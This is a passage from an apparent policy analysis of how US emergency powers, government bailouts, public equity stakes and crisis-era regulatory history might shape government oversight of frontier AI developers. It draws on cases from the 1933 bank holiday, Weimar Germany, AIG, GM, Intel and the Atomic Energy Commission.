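| Defense Production Act, Title I | President finds it necessary for national defence | Order computing power or services for the government first | Not alone, but AI's military value probably is |
| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | Block foreign customers or investors | Only if the cause is largely foreign |
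| Export controls | National security or foreign policy | Require licences for chips, models or foreign staff | No, but officials don't need an emergency |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Risk of sabotage or spying through a supplier | Remove the company from sensitive contracts | No |
| Civil Contingencies Act (UK) | Threat of serious damage to welfare, environment or security | Temporary regulations of almost any kind | Possibly for a banking collapse, hardly for unemployment |
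| Article 122 (EU) | "Economic situation", especially supply shortages | Levies, price limits, help for workers | Probably |

### Closing the banks in March 1933

When Franklin Roosevelt became president on March 4, 1933, frightened depositors were emptying the banks, and most states had already closed theirs or limited withdrawals. Two days later he ordered every bank in the country to shut. He relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act, a First World War law that let the president control dealings in gold and foreign currency. The law was a doubtful basis for closing banks in peacetime until Congress approved his order on March 9, after about 40 minutes of debate in the House.

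Officials then decided which banks were sound and let those reopen from March 13. Several thousand others stayed closed longer, some permanently. The economist William Silber finds in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (2009) that people put back more than half of their hoarded cash within two weeks. He gives much of the credit to the Emergency Banking Act, because it persuaded depositors that the government stood behind the reopened banks.

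This is the best precedent for the state-control argument. An executive stopped a whole industry within days, inspected it, and licensed the parts that passed. A similar measure for AI might halt all training of frontier models until testers had examined each developer.

But Roosevelt's officials could do this because the government and the states already employed bank examiners, who had the banks' records and knew how to compare a bank's assets with its debts. There is no equally reliable way to test whether a frontier model is safe, and CAISI employs few testers. If the president closed the AI laboratories for a week, CAISI could not inspect them before they reopened.

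Congress also changed the law in 1977, partly because the emergency declared in 1933 was still formally in force. It replaced the peacetime use of the Trading with the Enemy Act with IEEPA, which requires a foreign threat. A separate 1933 banking law would still let a president close the banks, but no equivalent law exists for AI laboratories.

### Germany's rule by decree from 1930

Germany between the world wars had governments with emergency powers but no parliamentary majority. Article 48 of the 1919 constitution let the president take the measures needed to restore public security and order if they were seriously disturbed or endangered. The Reichstag, the parliament, could demand that he withdraw those measures.

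In March 1930 Germany's coalition government collapsed in a dispute over how to pay for unemployment insurance. The new chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, had no majority, and in July the Reichstag rejected part of his budget plan. President Hindenburg enacted it by decree. When the Reichstag voted to cancel the decree, he dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new decree. In the September election the Nazi party went from 12 seats to 107, which made a stable majority even harder to find.

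Emergency decrees then largely replaced legislation. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930 and 5 in 1932, while the number of decrees rose from 5 to 66. Brüning used them mainly to cut wages, public salaries and benefits and to raise taxes. An economic crisis had satisfied a legal condition meant for disorder, and the government used the resulting powers to reduce the deficit.

After several large banks failed in the summer of 1931, Chancellor Brüning's government used a decree to create Germany's first national commissioner for supervising banks. So a government that rules by decree can set up a supervisor quickly if the crisis clearly comes from the industry concerned. But each of Brüning's decrees needed President Hindenburg's signature, and when Hindenburg lost confidence in him in May 1932, Brüning had to resign. An AI supervisor created by emergency order would likewise depend on one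 person's support.

### When governments declare emergencies

Two famous cases may not be typical. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared emergency rules across many countries. About nine in ten constitutions contain such rules, but they differ in who may declare an emergency, whether the legislature must approve it, and which powers the executive gains. Their paper *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018) finds that governments are more likely to declare an emergency if the constitution makes it easy.

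In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that the more a constitution favoured the executive in an emergency, the more people died in natural disasters of similar severity. Basic rights also suffered more where emergencies were easier to declare. Of the explanations they consider, they find it most plausible that some governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their own power.

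This is a correlation, and countries with strong emergency powers may be worse at handling disasters for other reasons. It also concerns natural disasters and constitutions, whereas American emergency powers come mostly from ordinary laws. Still, those laws have the features that Bjørnskov and Voigt's results give reason to avoid. The president can declare an emergency alone and gains access to well over a hundred statutory powers. If Congress passes a resolution to end the emergency, he can veto it. In 2025 the United States had more than forty national emergencies in force at once.

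If this explanation is right, an economic crisis makes a president more likely to use emergency powers on AI companies, but not more likely to use them to make AI safer. The president could use them to pursue any goal he already had before the crisis.

### Uses and threats since 2023

The first use of these powers on frontier AI came closest to oversight. In October 2023 President Biden used the DPA's power to collect information to order reports from developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protections against model theft, and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required such reports every quarter.

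Biden issued the order for security reasons, while the economy was growing. Critics argued that Congress had meant the power for surveys of industrial supplies, but no court ruled on this. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the department never completed its rule. The government had a legal right to developers' safety test results for a little over a year. Because that right came from an executive order, Trump could end it without a vote in Congress.

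The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 was about who controls how the military uses AI. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make the company comply, but instead declared it a supply-chain risk, a label the government had normally applied to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings, in March and April, were split between the two sides.

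Officials were also concerned with security here, but they used their power to remove a developer's restrictions on its own product. This is hard to reconcile with the state-control argument, which depends on closer control leading to more caution.

In June 2026 the government limited foreign access to Anthropic's models because it considered them too sensitive. The motive was security, as it had been in February, when the government treated the company as an unsafe supplier. Such limits can keep a dangerous capability from other countries for a while, but they don't affect how the developer trains its next model or how American customers use the current one.

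In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, made a broader threat. He said in an interview that he would use executive tools, including export controls, to check the behaviour of AI companies that did not cooperate with the government (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). This could support oversight if cooperation meant giving testers access to models. But cooperation could equally mean dropping restrictions on military use, as it did in the dispute with Anthropic.

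### The Nvidia episode

Only one of these cases involved worries about the economy. On November 12, 2026, Jensen Huang resigned over a personal scandal as chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train frontier models. AI shares were already falling, and his departure worsened the decline. The board said days later that it did not plan to bring him back, but on November 23 it voted unanimously to do so, according to Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*.

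The Washington Post then reported, citing three unnamed people, that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the DPA as leverage. The law doesn't let a president choose a company's chief executive. But one of the three, an administration official, said the government could have forced Nvidia to shift more production to military projects, which would have reduced its profits. *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, Attack of the Fanboy's summary of the report, adds that it is unclear whether anyone put the idea to Trump, Vice President JD Vance or Nvidia. A person familiar with the board's thinking said the board had not seen the discussions as a threat.

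The Pentagon denies the account. An unnamed official said that the conversations "never happened", according to Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law*. The evidence that officials discussed the DPA comes from three people, who are also anonymous.

The wider pressure on Nvidia is better established. Trump said publicly that he had spoken to the board, and Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* reports that he called into one of its meetings. Officials argued that Huang mattered to national security. Two people told the Post that Trump and Vance had also come to see Huang as uniquely able to steady the financial markets. Trump asked Vance to help arrange Huang's return while the scandal was lowering share prices.

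The administration was trying to support a company, and may have weakened oversight by doing so. Vance assured the board that the administration did not regard Huang as a security risk, although Nvidia was still investigating a foreign intelligence effort targeting him. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board suggested that Trump had gone further and promised not to punish the company over possible export-control violations if it took Huang back. If so, the government gave up some of its control over advanced chips to calm investors. Congress may still investigate, since Huang is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee in December.

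Bill Greenwalt, an expert on the DPA at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, told the Post that the law did not support tying up Nvidia in government contracts and that export controls would have worked better as leverage. Peter Harrell, a lawyer at Georgetown University, saw the administration as less interested in setting rules than in commanding particular companies, according to Head Topics' *Pentagon Denies Plan to Use Korean War Law*. A rule would set out what every developer has to test before releasing a model, whereas a command to one company settles one dispute, and other developers learn from it mainly to stay on good terms with the president.

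### Using emergency powers to speed AI up

The same laws can help developers build faster. A company that wants to connect a new data centre to electricity may wait years for transformers, turbines and power lines. Supporters of faster construction have proposed using the DPA to finance this equipment or to give data centres priority in receiving it. A Title I order could give them priority within weeks by diverting transformers from other buyers.

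The administration has already used emergency powers to support energy production. Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025, based partly on a forecast that the next generation of technology would need far more power. In April 2026 he used Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to support gas pipelines, liquefied natural gas and coal. Mondaq's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under The Defense Production Act* describes another order giving the secretaries of energy and the interior their own DPA powers over energy production and distribution. The Energy Department has also used emergency orders under the Federal Power Act to keep coal plants running past their planned closing dates. These measures remove one of the main limits on how quickly AI developers can expand, but they are not simply subsidies for AI, because homes and factories use the electricity too.

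Ordinary legislation can do the same. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed a bipartisan law that speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects and limits lawsuits against them (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). It also makes new data centres pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply. Congress passed this law but apparently not the CAISSI bill.

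A president would probably use these powers differently depending on the type of crisis. In a displacement slump, he could slow the companies down by ordering computing power away from them or cutting off their foreign sales. In an investment bust, he would probably want to keep them building. He could use the DPA to buy computing time that nobody else wanted, or to lend money to a developer that could no longer borrow from banks. The government would then be overseeing a company that owed it money, and might end up owning part of that company.

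## Bailouts, public shares and nationalization

A government that lends money to an AI developer can attach conditions to the loan, and one that owns shares may get a vote on what the company does. The government can demand more in an investment bust, when developers need cash and it may be the only one offering any, than in a displacement boom, when developers have plenty of cash and the government wants part of it.

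### Who needs whose money

Suppose a developer will run out of cash in a month. Its shares will be worth 50 billion dollars if it survives and nothing if it goes bankrupt. If no private investor will help, the owners are better off accepting a government bailout in exchange for 80 percent of the company, because they keep shares worth 10 billion. They would probably also agree to let government testers approve each new model. But if a private investor offers the same cash for 20 percent, the owners keep 40 billion, and the government can no longer insist on conditions.

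The government also loses much of its bargaining power if it fears the bankruptcy as much as the owners do. If the developer's collapse would bring down several banks, officials can't credibly threaten to let it happen.

In a boom, developers can threaten governments. Ireland shows how far a government may go to keep companies that pay much of its tax. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect 13 billion euros in unpaid tax from Apple, and Ireland went to court to avoid collecting it. Ireland said it had applied its own law correctly, but it also had an obvious interest in staying attractive to multinationals. The EU's highest court ruled against Ireland in 2024.

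A government that relied on frontier developers for revenue might treat them similarly. The developers could warn that a strict testing rule would lead them to build their next data centre abroad, or would delay a product and the taxes on it. The threat would be less effective in the United States than in Ireland, because the developers' staff and many of their customers are already in the United States.

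### AIG and General Motors

American International Group (AIG), an insurer, had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage investments, and by mid-September 2008 it could not pay what it owed. On September 16 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to 85 billion dollars for two years at more than 11 percent interest. As part of the price of the loan, the government also got a 79.9 percent stake in the company, for which it paid almost nothing. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson replaced AIG's chief executive, who had been in the job for three months.

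The loan agreement restricted AIG's dividends and new borrowing, and Federal Reserve staff monitored the company closely. Three independent trustees voted the government's shares. Neither group ran the insurance business, and their control was limited. In March 2009 AIG paid 165 million dollars in bonuses to staff of the unit that had nearly ruined it, because it had promised them in contracts signed before the rescue. Officials also asked banks to accept less than full value for their contracts with AIG. Most refused, and the banks got the full amount.

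The government eventually committed a total of about $182 billion to AIG, and its stake rose to 92 percent. It sold its last ordinary shares in December 2012. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve together gained nearly $23 billion.

Officials went further at General Motors. President Bush lent the company 13.4 billion dollars in December 2008 on condition that it produce a credible plan to survive. President Obama's advisers rejected the plan in March 2009, made the chief executive resign and gave the company 60 days to write a better plan. GM then went through bankruptcy in 40 days and kept four of its eight American brands.

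The Treasury put about 50 billion dollars into GM. Most of that became a 60.8 percent share of the new company, and the Treasury chose most of the first board. Obama promised that officials would not manage the business, and they mostly didn't. But in 2009, when GM planned to close a parts warehouse in Massachusetts, the congressman Barney Frank called its chief executive and got the closure postponed. The Treasury began selling its shares in November 2010 and sold the last of them in December 2013, at a loss of more than 10 billion dollars.

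Officials had the most power over both companies just before the bailout money arrived. They used that power to replace chief executives, take majority stakes and, at GM, redesign the business. Afterwards they tried to behave like ordinary investors who wanted to sell. A government that wants safety conditions from a failing AI developer therefore has to put them in the first agreement. Officials may have to write that agreement over a weekend, so they would need a list of conditions ready before the crisis.

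They would also need legal authority to pay. In 2010 Congress barred the Federal Reserve from emergency lending to rescue a single failing company. The fund that paid for the GM rescue can't make new investments either. An AI rescue on that scale would probably need either a new law, which Krugman doubts Congress could agree on, or a strained use of loans under the Defense Production Act.

### The Intel deal

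The government's 2025 deal with Intel, a struggling American chip maker, gave it far less control. That August, Trump announced that the government would pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9 percent of the company. Days earlier, he had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign over his past ties to China. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* reports that the money came from federal support that Intel had already won but not yet received.

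The government's stake in Intel is passive. According to Intel's filing, it comes with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The government can buy another 5 percent at 20 dollars a share, but only if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. The government also gave up its right, under certain conditions, to reclaim an earlier 2.2 billion dollar grant or share in the profits. It thereby traded some influence over what Intel did with public money for an investment that might gain value.

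By April 2026 the stake was worth 36 billion dollars, a paper gain of 27 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. In May, Fortune (2026) quoted Trump as saying he should have asked for more.

A 9.9 percent stake in an AI developer on the same terms would not entitle its owner to see test results. A "golden share", which carries special rights whatever its value, would be more useful. The government got one in U.S. Steel in 2025 and can use it to veto some corporate decisions. A golden share in an AI developer could let officials block a release without paying for any of the company, though they would still need testers to tell them when to use it.

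| Deal | What the government provided | What it received | Control over the company | End of the holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG, 2008 | Loan of up to 85 billion dollars, later much more | 79.9 percent, later 92 percent | New chief executive, loan restrictions, trustees with a majority of votes | December 2012, at a profit |
| General Motors, 2009 | About 50 billion dollars | 60.8 percent | New chief executive, most of the board, restructuring | December 2013, at a loss |
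| Intel, 2025 | 8.9 billion dollars already promised as grants | 9.9 percent | No board seat or information rights | Still held |
| U.S. Steel, 2025 | Approval of its sale to Nippon Steel | A golden share | Veto over some decisions | Still held |

### Proposals for AI companies in 2026

Trump began to talk publicly about shares in AI developers in June 2026. He said there was so much money in AI that "pieces could be given to the American public" (Deutscher 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). One version of the idea would pay households a dividend. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

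Trump's reasons are mainly financial. Fortune reported that he defended federal stakes as a way to strengthen industry and deal with the national debt. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Reportedly Wants The Fed To Stop Raising Rates* says he also describes a stake as fair payment when the government helps a company solve a problem. He doesn't present ownership as a way to make AI safer in any of these remarks.

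OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the idea with White House officials for more than a year. In July he was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5 percent of its shares to a public fund, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI's stated reason is that people who own no investments should share in the growth AI brings. OpenAI would presumably also benefit if the government earned money when the company did well, and if every rival gave up the same share, OpenAI would not be at a disadvantage.

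The sums are small for a government. OpenAI was worth 1.25 trillion dollars in November, so 5 percent of it would be worth 62.5 billion. That is enough for a one-time payment of about 180 dollars to each American, or to cover the federal deficit for about 12 days.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would take ten times as much, requiring AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales to hand over half their shares as a one-time tax. The bill is described in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. Sanders wants the board to be able to stop developments that would harm the public, including decisions that would put many people out of work. Of the proposals to take shares, only his is designed to give the public control over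 what the companies do.

Sanders values the fund at nearly 7 trillion dollars and would spend 5 percent of that each year, or about 350 billion, partly on payments of 1,000 dollars a person. The fund could not sell its shares, so he expects the money to come from dividends. It would own only half of each company, so the companies would have to pay out 700 billion dollars a year. By Bernstein's figures, the AI industry's revenue is under 300 billion, although the tax might reach companies he didn't count. Sanders told AP in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) that the public would lose nothing "even if there is a bust in the bubble". He is right about the shares, because taxpayers would not have paid for them, but households that had come to rely on the payments would lose them.

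Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, thinks AI companies may end up asking the government to take them over. In a September interview reported in NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*, he argued that a company whose product carries unlimited risks also faces unlimited liability. Its customers could sue it for more than it could pay, and no investor would want to buy its shares. Karp said its only option would be to give the government half the business. The company's value would then collapse, he added, and the rest of the market might fall too.

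Instead of nationalizing AI companies, Congress could limit their liability, as it did for nuclear power companies in 1957. Companies would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them, so the Price-Anderson Act made them buy 60 million dollars of private insurance, added 500 million in government cover and limited their liability to the total. AI companies would surely prefer such a limit to a takeover. It would keep them private but give them less reason to be careful.

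Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who later threatened uncooperative developers with export controls, opposes both nationalization and partial stakes. In September he said that the government should not "get in the middle" of such large companies, according to BOL News. He would rather enforce existing law when a product causes harm than approve products in advance. His opposition to government ownership is consistent with his export control threat if the aim is to influence companies without becoming responsible for them.

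In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, argues more broadly against both "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) and "soft" nationalization (equity stakes or profit-sharing). In both, he says, officials end up choosing which companies deserve support and which technical approaches they should pursue, so fewer ideas get tried. He would use broad taxes if the public needs a share of the gains, and rules that apply to everyone if AI causes harm.

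His objection applies more to a stake in one favoured company than to small stakes in all the leading ones. But even small stakes in all the current leaders would give the government a reason to protect them from newcomers. His alternative, a tax on AI profits, would raise little in a bust, when those profits disappear.

By early December 2026, the government had taken no share of a frontier AI developer under any of these proposals.

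| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Does it depend on economic distress? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's stakes in AI developers | In an interview published on October 1 he ruled out nationalization but said he "might" take stakes; no deal has followed | No; he wants returns for the public |
| Trump's stake in Nvidia | He has discussed it inside the White House but not with the company | Hardly; it followed a fall in share prices, but Nvidia does not need the money |
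| Altman's 5 percent from each company | No agreement reported since July | No; he wants to share growth |
| Sanders's 50 percent | Not law; it lapses when the present Congress ends in January | No; it even forbids the fund to bail out AI companies |
| Karp's prediction | No developer is known to have asked for nationalization | No; it depends on lawsuits |

The October interview is in Stan (2026), *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic and the administration both deny discussing a stake in Anthropic. Democrats will control Congress from January, which slightly improves a new Sanders bill's chances, but Trump could veto it. Democrats are more likely to investigate the stakes the government already has. It owns parts of 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

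OpenAI's latest fundraising suggests why no one is considering a rescue yet. The company had wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It lowered its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion and delayed its stock-market listing, as investors worried about the cost of AI infrastructure. It had still raised $11 billion by November 6, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). A company that can still raise that much privately does not need to give the government a veto over its releases in exchange for money.

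### Does an owner make a good overseer?

In theory, a public owner has some advantages over a regulator. It can appoint directors who see internal documents, while CAISI has to ask for access. If it held large shares in every developer, it would also gain little from one of them beating the others and could lose heavily from a catastrophe. An owner with half the votes in every company could direct them all to slow down together, while a regulator can only forbid things. Sanders's fund could in principle do this, but a 5 percent shareholder could not.

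The case of General Motors suggests that a public stake in a company does not guarantee closer safety oversight. Some GM cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM engineers had known about problems with the switch for years. The Treasury owned most of the company for more than a year and part of it for another three years, but the recalls began only in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares. GM's compensation fund linked 124 deaths to the defect.

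Nothing suggests that Treasury officials knew. They were watching sales and costs because they wanted to recover the public's money. In 2007 and 2010, the car safety regulator, part of the same government, looked at reports of airbags that failed to open, and both times it decided against a formal investigation. If the government owned most of an AI developer, a dangerous ability in one of its models could go unnoticed in the same way, because the directors might hear a lot about revenue and never ask what the testers had found.

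The Atomic Energy Commission had far more technical knowledge but two conflicting jobs. Congress created it in 1946 to control everything nuclear in the United States, including the weapons programme. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the commission both to help the industry grow and to keep it safe. The same commissioners paid for reactor research, helped companies build their first plants and decided whether those plants were safe enough to license.

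The conflict affected what the commission told the public. In 1957 it published an estimate that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. When its scientists updated the study for larger reactors in the mid-1960s, the figure rose to about 45,000. The commission did not release the update until 1973, after critics threatened to sue for it. Its officials had reason to doubt the new figure, because the scientists had assumed that every safety system failed and had not accounted for how unlikely that was. But the officials knew that publishing it would hurt the industry they were supposed to promote.

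In the early 1970s, small-scale tests raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor core. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own researchers said its cooling rules were not cautious enough. This is a point in favour of the combined agency, since it employed people who understood the problem well enough to object, although they had trouble getting their superiors to listen.

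Congress split the commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, while another agency took over research and weapons. One reason was distrust of the old arrangement, and another was the 1973 oil crisis, which made Congress want an agency that could develop new energy sources quickly. The economic shock improved oversight almost as a by-product, because an agency whose only job was to promote energy could not also be the regulator.

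The split did not change attitudes at once. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulator. The government's own weapons factories had the least independent oversight and stayed largely outside the regulator's authority. At one of them, Hanford in Washington state, operators had deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air in 1949 as part of a secret experiment. People who lived nearby did not find out until 1986.

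A government that took over an AI developer could avoid some of this by keeping the testers in a separate agency, with their own budget and the right to publish their findings. The US government's current stakes in companies have no comparable protection. CBS News reports that Democrats worry about the lack of safeguards to stop the holdings from influencing permits and other regulatory decisions. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams.

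### Relaxing oversight to protect growth

A crisis could also lead the government to weaken oversight on purpose, which neither the drain argument nor the state-control argument predicts. The government might keep its testers and stay fully aware of AI, but demand less from developers because it needs their growth and taxes.

American regulators did something like this for the savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans. When interest rates soared around 1980, most of these lenders owed more than their loans were worth. Closing them would have cost many times what the government's deposit insurance fund held. Largely for that reason, regulators lowered the capital each lender had to keep, from 5 percent to 3 percent, and accepted generous accounting, while Congress let the lenders make riskier investments in the hope that they would recover. Many gambled and lost,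 and the crisis eventually cost taxpayers about 124 billion dollars.

Britain relaxed its supervision of banks in good times. Before 2007, finance paid a growing share of British taxes, and Gordon Brown, then in charge of the Treasury, promised business a light and limited touch from regulators. Adair Turner, who took over the financial regulator in 2008, told Parliament that the regulator had been under political pressure to supervise banks lightly. After the bank Northern Rock failed in 2007, the regulator's own review found that it had supervised the bank poorly. In a displacement boom, a government might similarly hesitate to restrict the companies whose taxes pay for its hospitals.

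Trump reasons similarly about AI. He told TIME (2026) that regulators "can put you out of business", that companies were investing trillions of dollars in the country, and that growth could pay off the national debt. Mint's *The high political cost of Trump’s loyalty to Jensen Huang* describes his second term as a bet that whatever is good for AI companies is good for America.

Export controls are a more concrete example. Under a January 2026 rule, the US government takes a share of the proceeds from sales of certain AI chips to China. Mint's *Maybe I should do it* puts that share at roughly 15 to 20 percent, so the government would earn about $1.5 to $2 billion by approving $10 billion of sales and nothing if it refused them on security grounds. The rule may still limit which chips China gets, but it gives the government a financial reason to approve sales.

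This evidence doesn't show that a shortage of money caused the relaxed attitude. Trump told TIME that the country had never had such growth, and he had opposed AI regulation long before share prices fell in November. He would probably resist new rules in a boom or a bust. The savings and loan case is better evidence of a shortage's effects, but in that case the government had promised to repay the lenders' deposits. If an AI developer failed, the government would face no comparable bill unless it had already lent the company money or bought its shares.

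Voters may also oppose this course. Stan cites a poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed building data centres, and Mint reports a backlash from people who fear for their jobs and resent special deals for insiders. Congress tightened the rules for banks after 2008, even though the economy was still weak, because voters blamed the banks. If voters blamed AI companies for unemployment, a president who relaxed the rules for those companies would be taking a serious political risk.

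Governments seem most likely to relax oversight of frontier AI in an investment bust that voters blame on high interest rates or a scandal rather than on AI. Pension funds would be losing money, construction workers would be losing jobs, and AI developers could say that one more rule would put them out of business. A government that had just bought shares in those developers would also have its own money at risk.

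A government that wants to please AI companies would probably not need to close a testing agency. It can keep voluntary testing, which burdens the companies little, and drop the rules that would make them delay a release. In January 2025 a British government desperate for growth replaced the chair of its competition regulator with a former head of Amazon's UK business, but it went on funding the AI Security Institute.

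## How long crises take to produce regulators

A government that is lenient with AI companies during a crisis may still impose strict rules on them later, as Congress did with the banks in 2010. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan* that crises usually leave governments with more power. If he is right, the drain argument might describe the first year or two of an AI-caused crisis and the state-control argument the years after that. But the new regulators would help little if they started work after the alignment window had closed, or if Congress gave them a different job.

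### Higgs's ratchet

In an Econlib article, Higgs describes how the US government grew in bursts during the two world wars and the Great Depression. Officials later gave up many of their wartime powers, but never all of them. He calls this the ratchet effect. Anderson (1988) explains the mechanism in a review of *Crisis and Leviathan*.

1. In a crisis, the public demands that the government do something.
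2. Officials choose measures whose costs are hard to see, such as price controls, so voters underestimate what they are paying.
3. Voters come to approve of active government and support more of it.
4. When the crisis ends, the new agencies fight to survive, and most of them succeed.

Higgs's examples include New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which dates from the Depression. A temporary body can also become a model for later ones. According to the Independent Institute, a libertarian research group where Higgs is a senior fellow, the War Finance Corporation of the First World War was the model for the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which lent money during the Depression. In 1940 Congress let the later corporation buy shares in companies that dealt in strategic materials.

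In Higgs's account, a crisis enlarges the government only if leaders believe it should grow. In the depression of 1893 to 1896, unemployment reached 18 percent and jobless men marched on Washington to demand relief. President Grover Cleveland refused because he thought the Constitution left such matters to local government and charity. President Trump's beliefs could favor or limit expansion, since he readily intervenes in individual companies but dislikes general rules for them.

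Critics have mostly attacked the ratchet as a theory of government spending. Anderson points out that Higgs's spending data begin in 1900, so they leave out the decades after the Civil War, perhaps the worst crisis in American history. Government at all levels shrank from about 6 percent of the economy in the 1870s to 3.8 percent in the early 1900s. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, looked at federal spending since 1800. After allowing for war-related spending and for the way one year's budget tends to resemble the last, he could clearly identify only two ratchets, from the First World War and the Great Depression.

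The economist Tyler Cowen objected that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet still developed one of the largest governments in the developed world. Bryan Caplan replied in Econlib (2014) that Sweden had not really escaped the Second World War, since its government's share of the economy rose by 25 percentage points during the war, compared with 35 in the United States. Cowen answered that Swedish spending then fell back to its earlier trend, whereas a ratchet would have kept it higher. Cowen seems to be right, because neither a war nor a depression can explain why Swedish government spending rose from 31 percent of GDP in 1960 to 60 percent in 1980.

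In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs says his fellow economists have misunderstood the ratchet effect, which he always meant to cover the government's scope and power as well as its spending. He adds that crises also change people. Many ambitious young Americans who worked for the government during the Second World War kept their taste for power and their contacts for decades.

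This version of the theory is the relevant one for AI because a law that let CAISSI block the release of a dangerous model would greatly increase the government's power while adding little to federal spending.

Powers can also disappear. Trump ended Biden's reporting rule for AI developers in a day. In February 2025, the acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress had created after the 2008 crisis, ordered its staff to stop nearly all their work. Regulators are probably most likely to keep their powers when they have both a statute and a large group of people who would miss them. Millions of depositors would notice if the government stopped insuring their savings, but few people would notice an end to its testing of AI models, at least until something went wrong.

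### Money in days, regulators in years

The table compares how quickly American officials acted in three crises. Times in brackets run from the first shock.

| Crisis | First shock | First emergency money or order | New regulatory law | New body at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Depression | October 28, 1929: share prices fall nearly 13 percent | Within days: the New York Fed buys government bonds and lends to banks | June 16, 1933: Banking Act (almost 44 months); June 6, 1934: Securities Exchange Act (55 months) | January 1, 1934: the FDIC starts insuring bank deposits (50 months); July 2, 1934: the SEC's first commissioners take office (56 months) |
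| Financial crisis | September 15, 2008: Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy | September 16: the Federal Reserve agrees to rescue AIG (1 day); October 3: Congress approves 700 billion dollars for banks (18 days) | July 21, 2010: Dodd-Frank Act (22 months) | October 1, 2010: a council on financial stability first meets (over 24 months); July 21, 2011: the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opens (34 months) |
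| COVID-19 | February 24, 2020: share prices fall more than 3 percent | March 3: the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates (8 days); March 27: Congress approves about 2.2 trillion dollars (32 days) | None comparable; in December 2022 a law creates a White House pandemic office (34 months) | August 2023: the office's first director starts work (41 months) |

*Stock Market Crash of 1929*, by Richardson, Komai and colleagues, reports that other officials accused the New York Fed of exceeding its authority. The New York Fed could act anyway because it already had money and staff. A new regulator needs a law, a budget, a head and employees before it can act.

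The delay looks much shorter if it is measured from the bank closures. President Roosevelt closed the banks on March 6, 1933, and signed the Banking Act a little over three months later. The FDIC's *A Brief History of Deposit Insurance in the United States* (1998) describes how the new agency hired its staff and examined nearly 8,000 state banks in the last months of that year. Only nine banks failed in 1934, compared with more than 9,000 in the previous four years. Congress and the new agency could therefore work fast. Most of the 44 months passed under President Hoover, before the banks closed and the country had a president who wanted a large reform.

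An AI crisis could face the same problem. Trump's term lasts until January 2029, and Congress would need his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to create a regulator. If a crisis began in January 2027 and he refused to sign, two years could pass before a new president took office.

Congress sometimes creates an agency much faster. It set up the Transportation Security Administration 69 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and within a year federal screeners were working at airports across the country. Almost everyone agreed on what had gone wrong, and private companies were already screening passengers, so the government could take over an existing job. A new AI regulator would have neither advantage if people disagreed about what caused a recession and there was no standard test for dangerous models.

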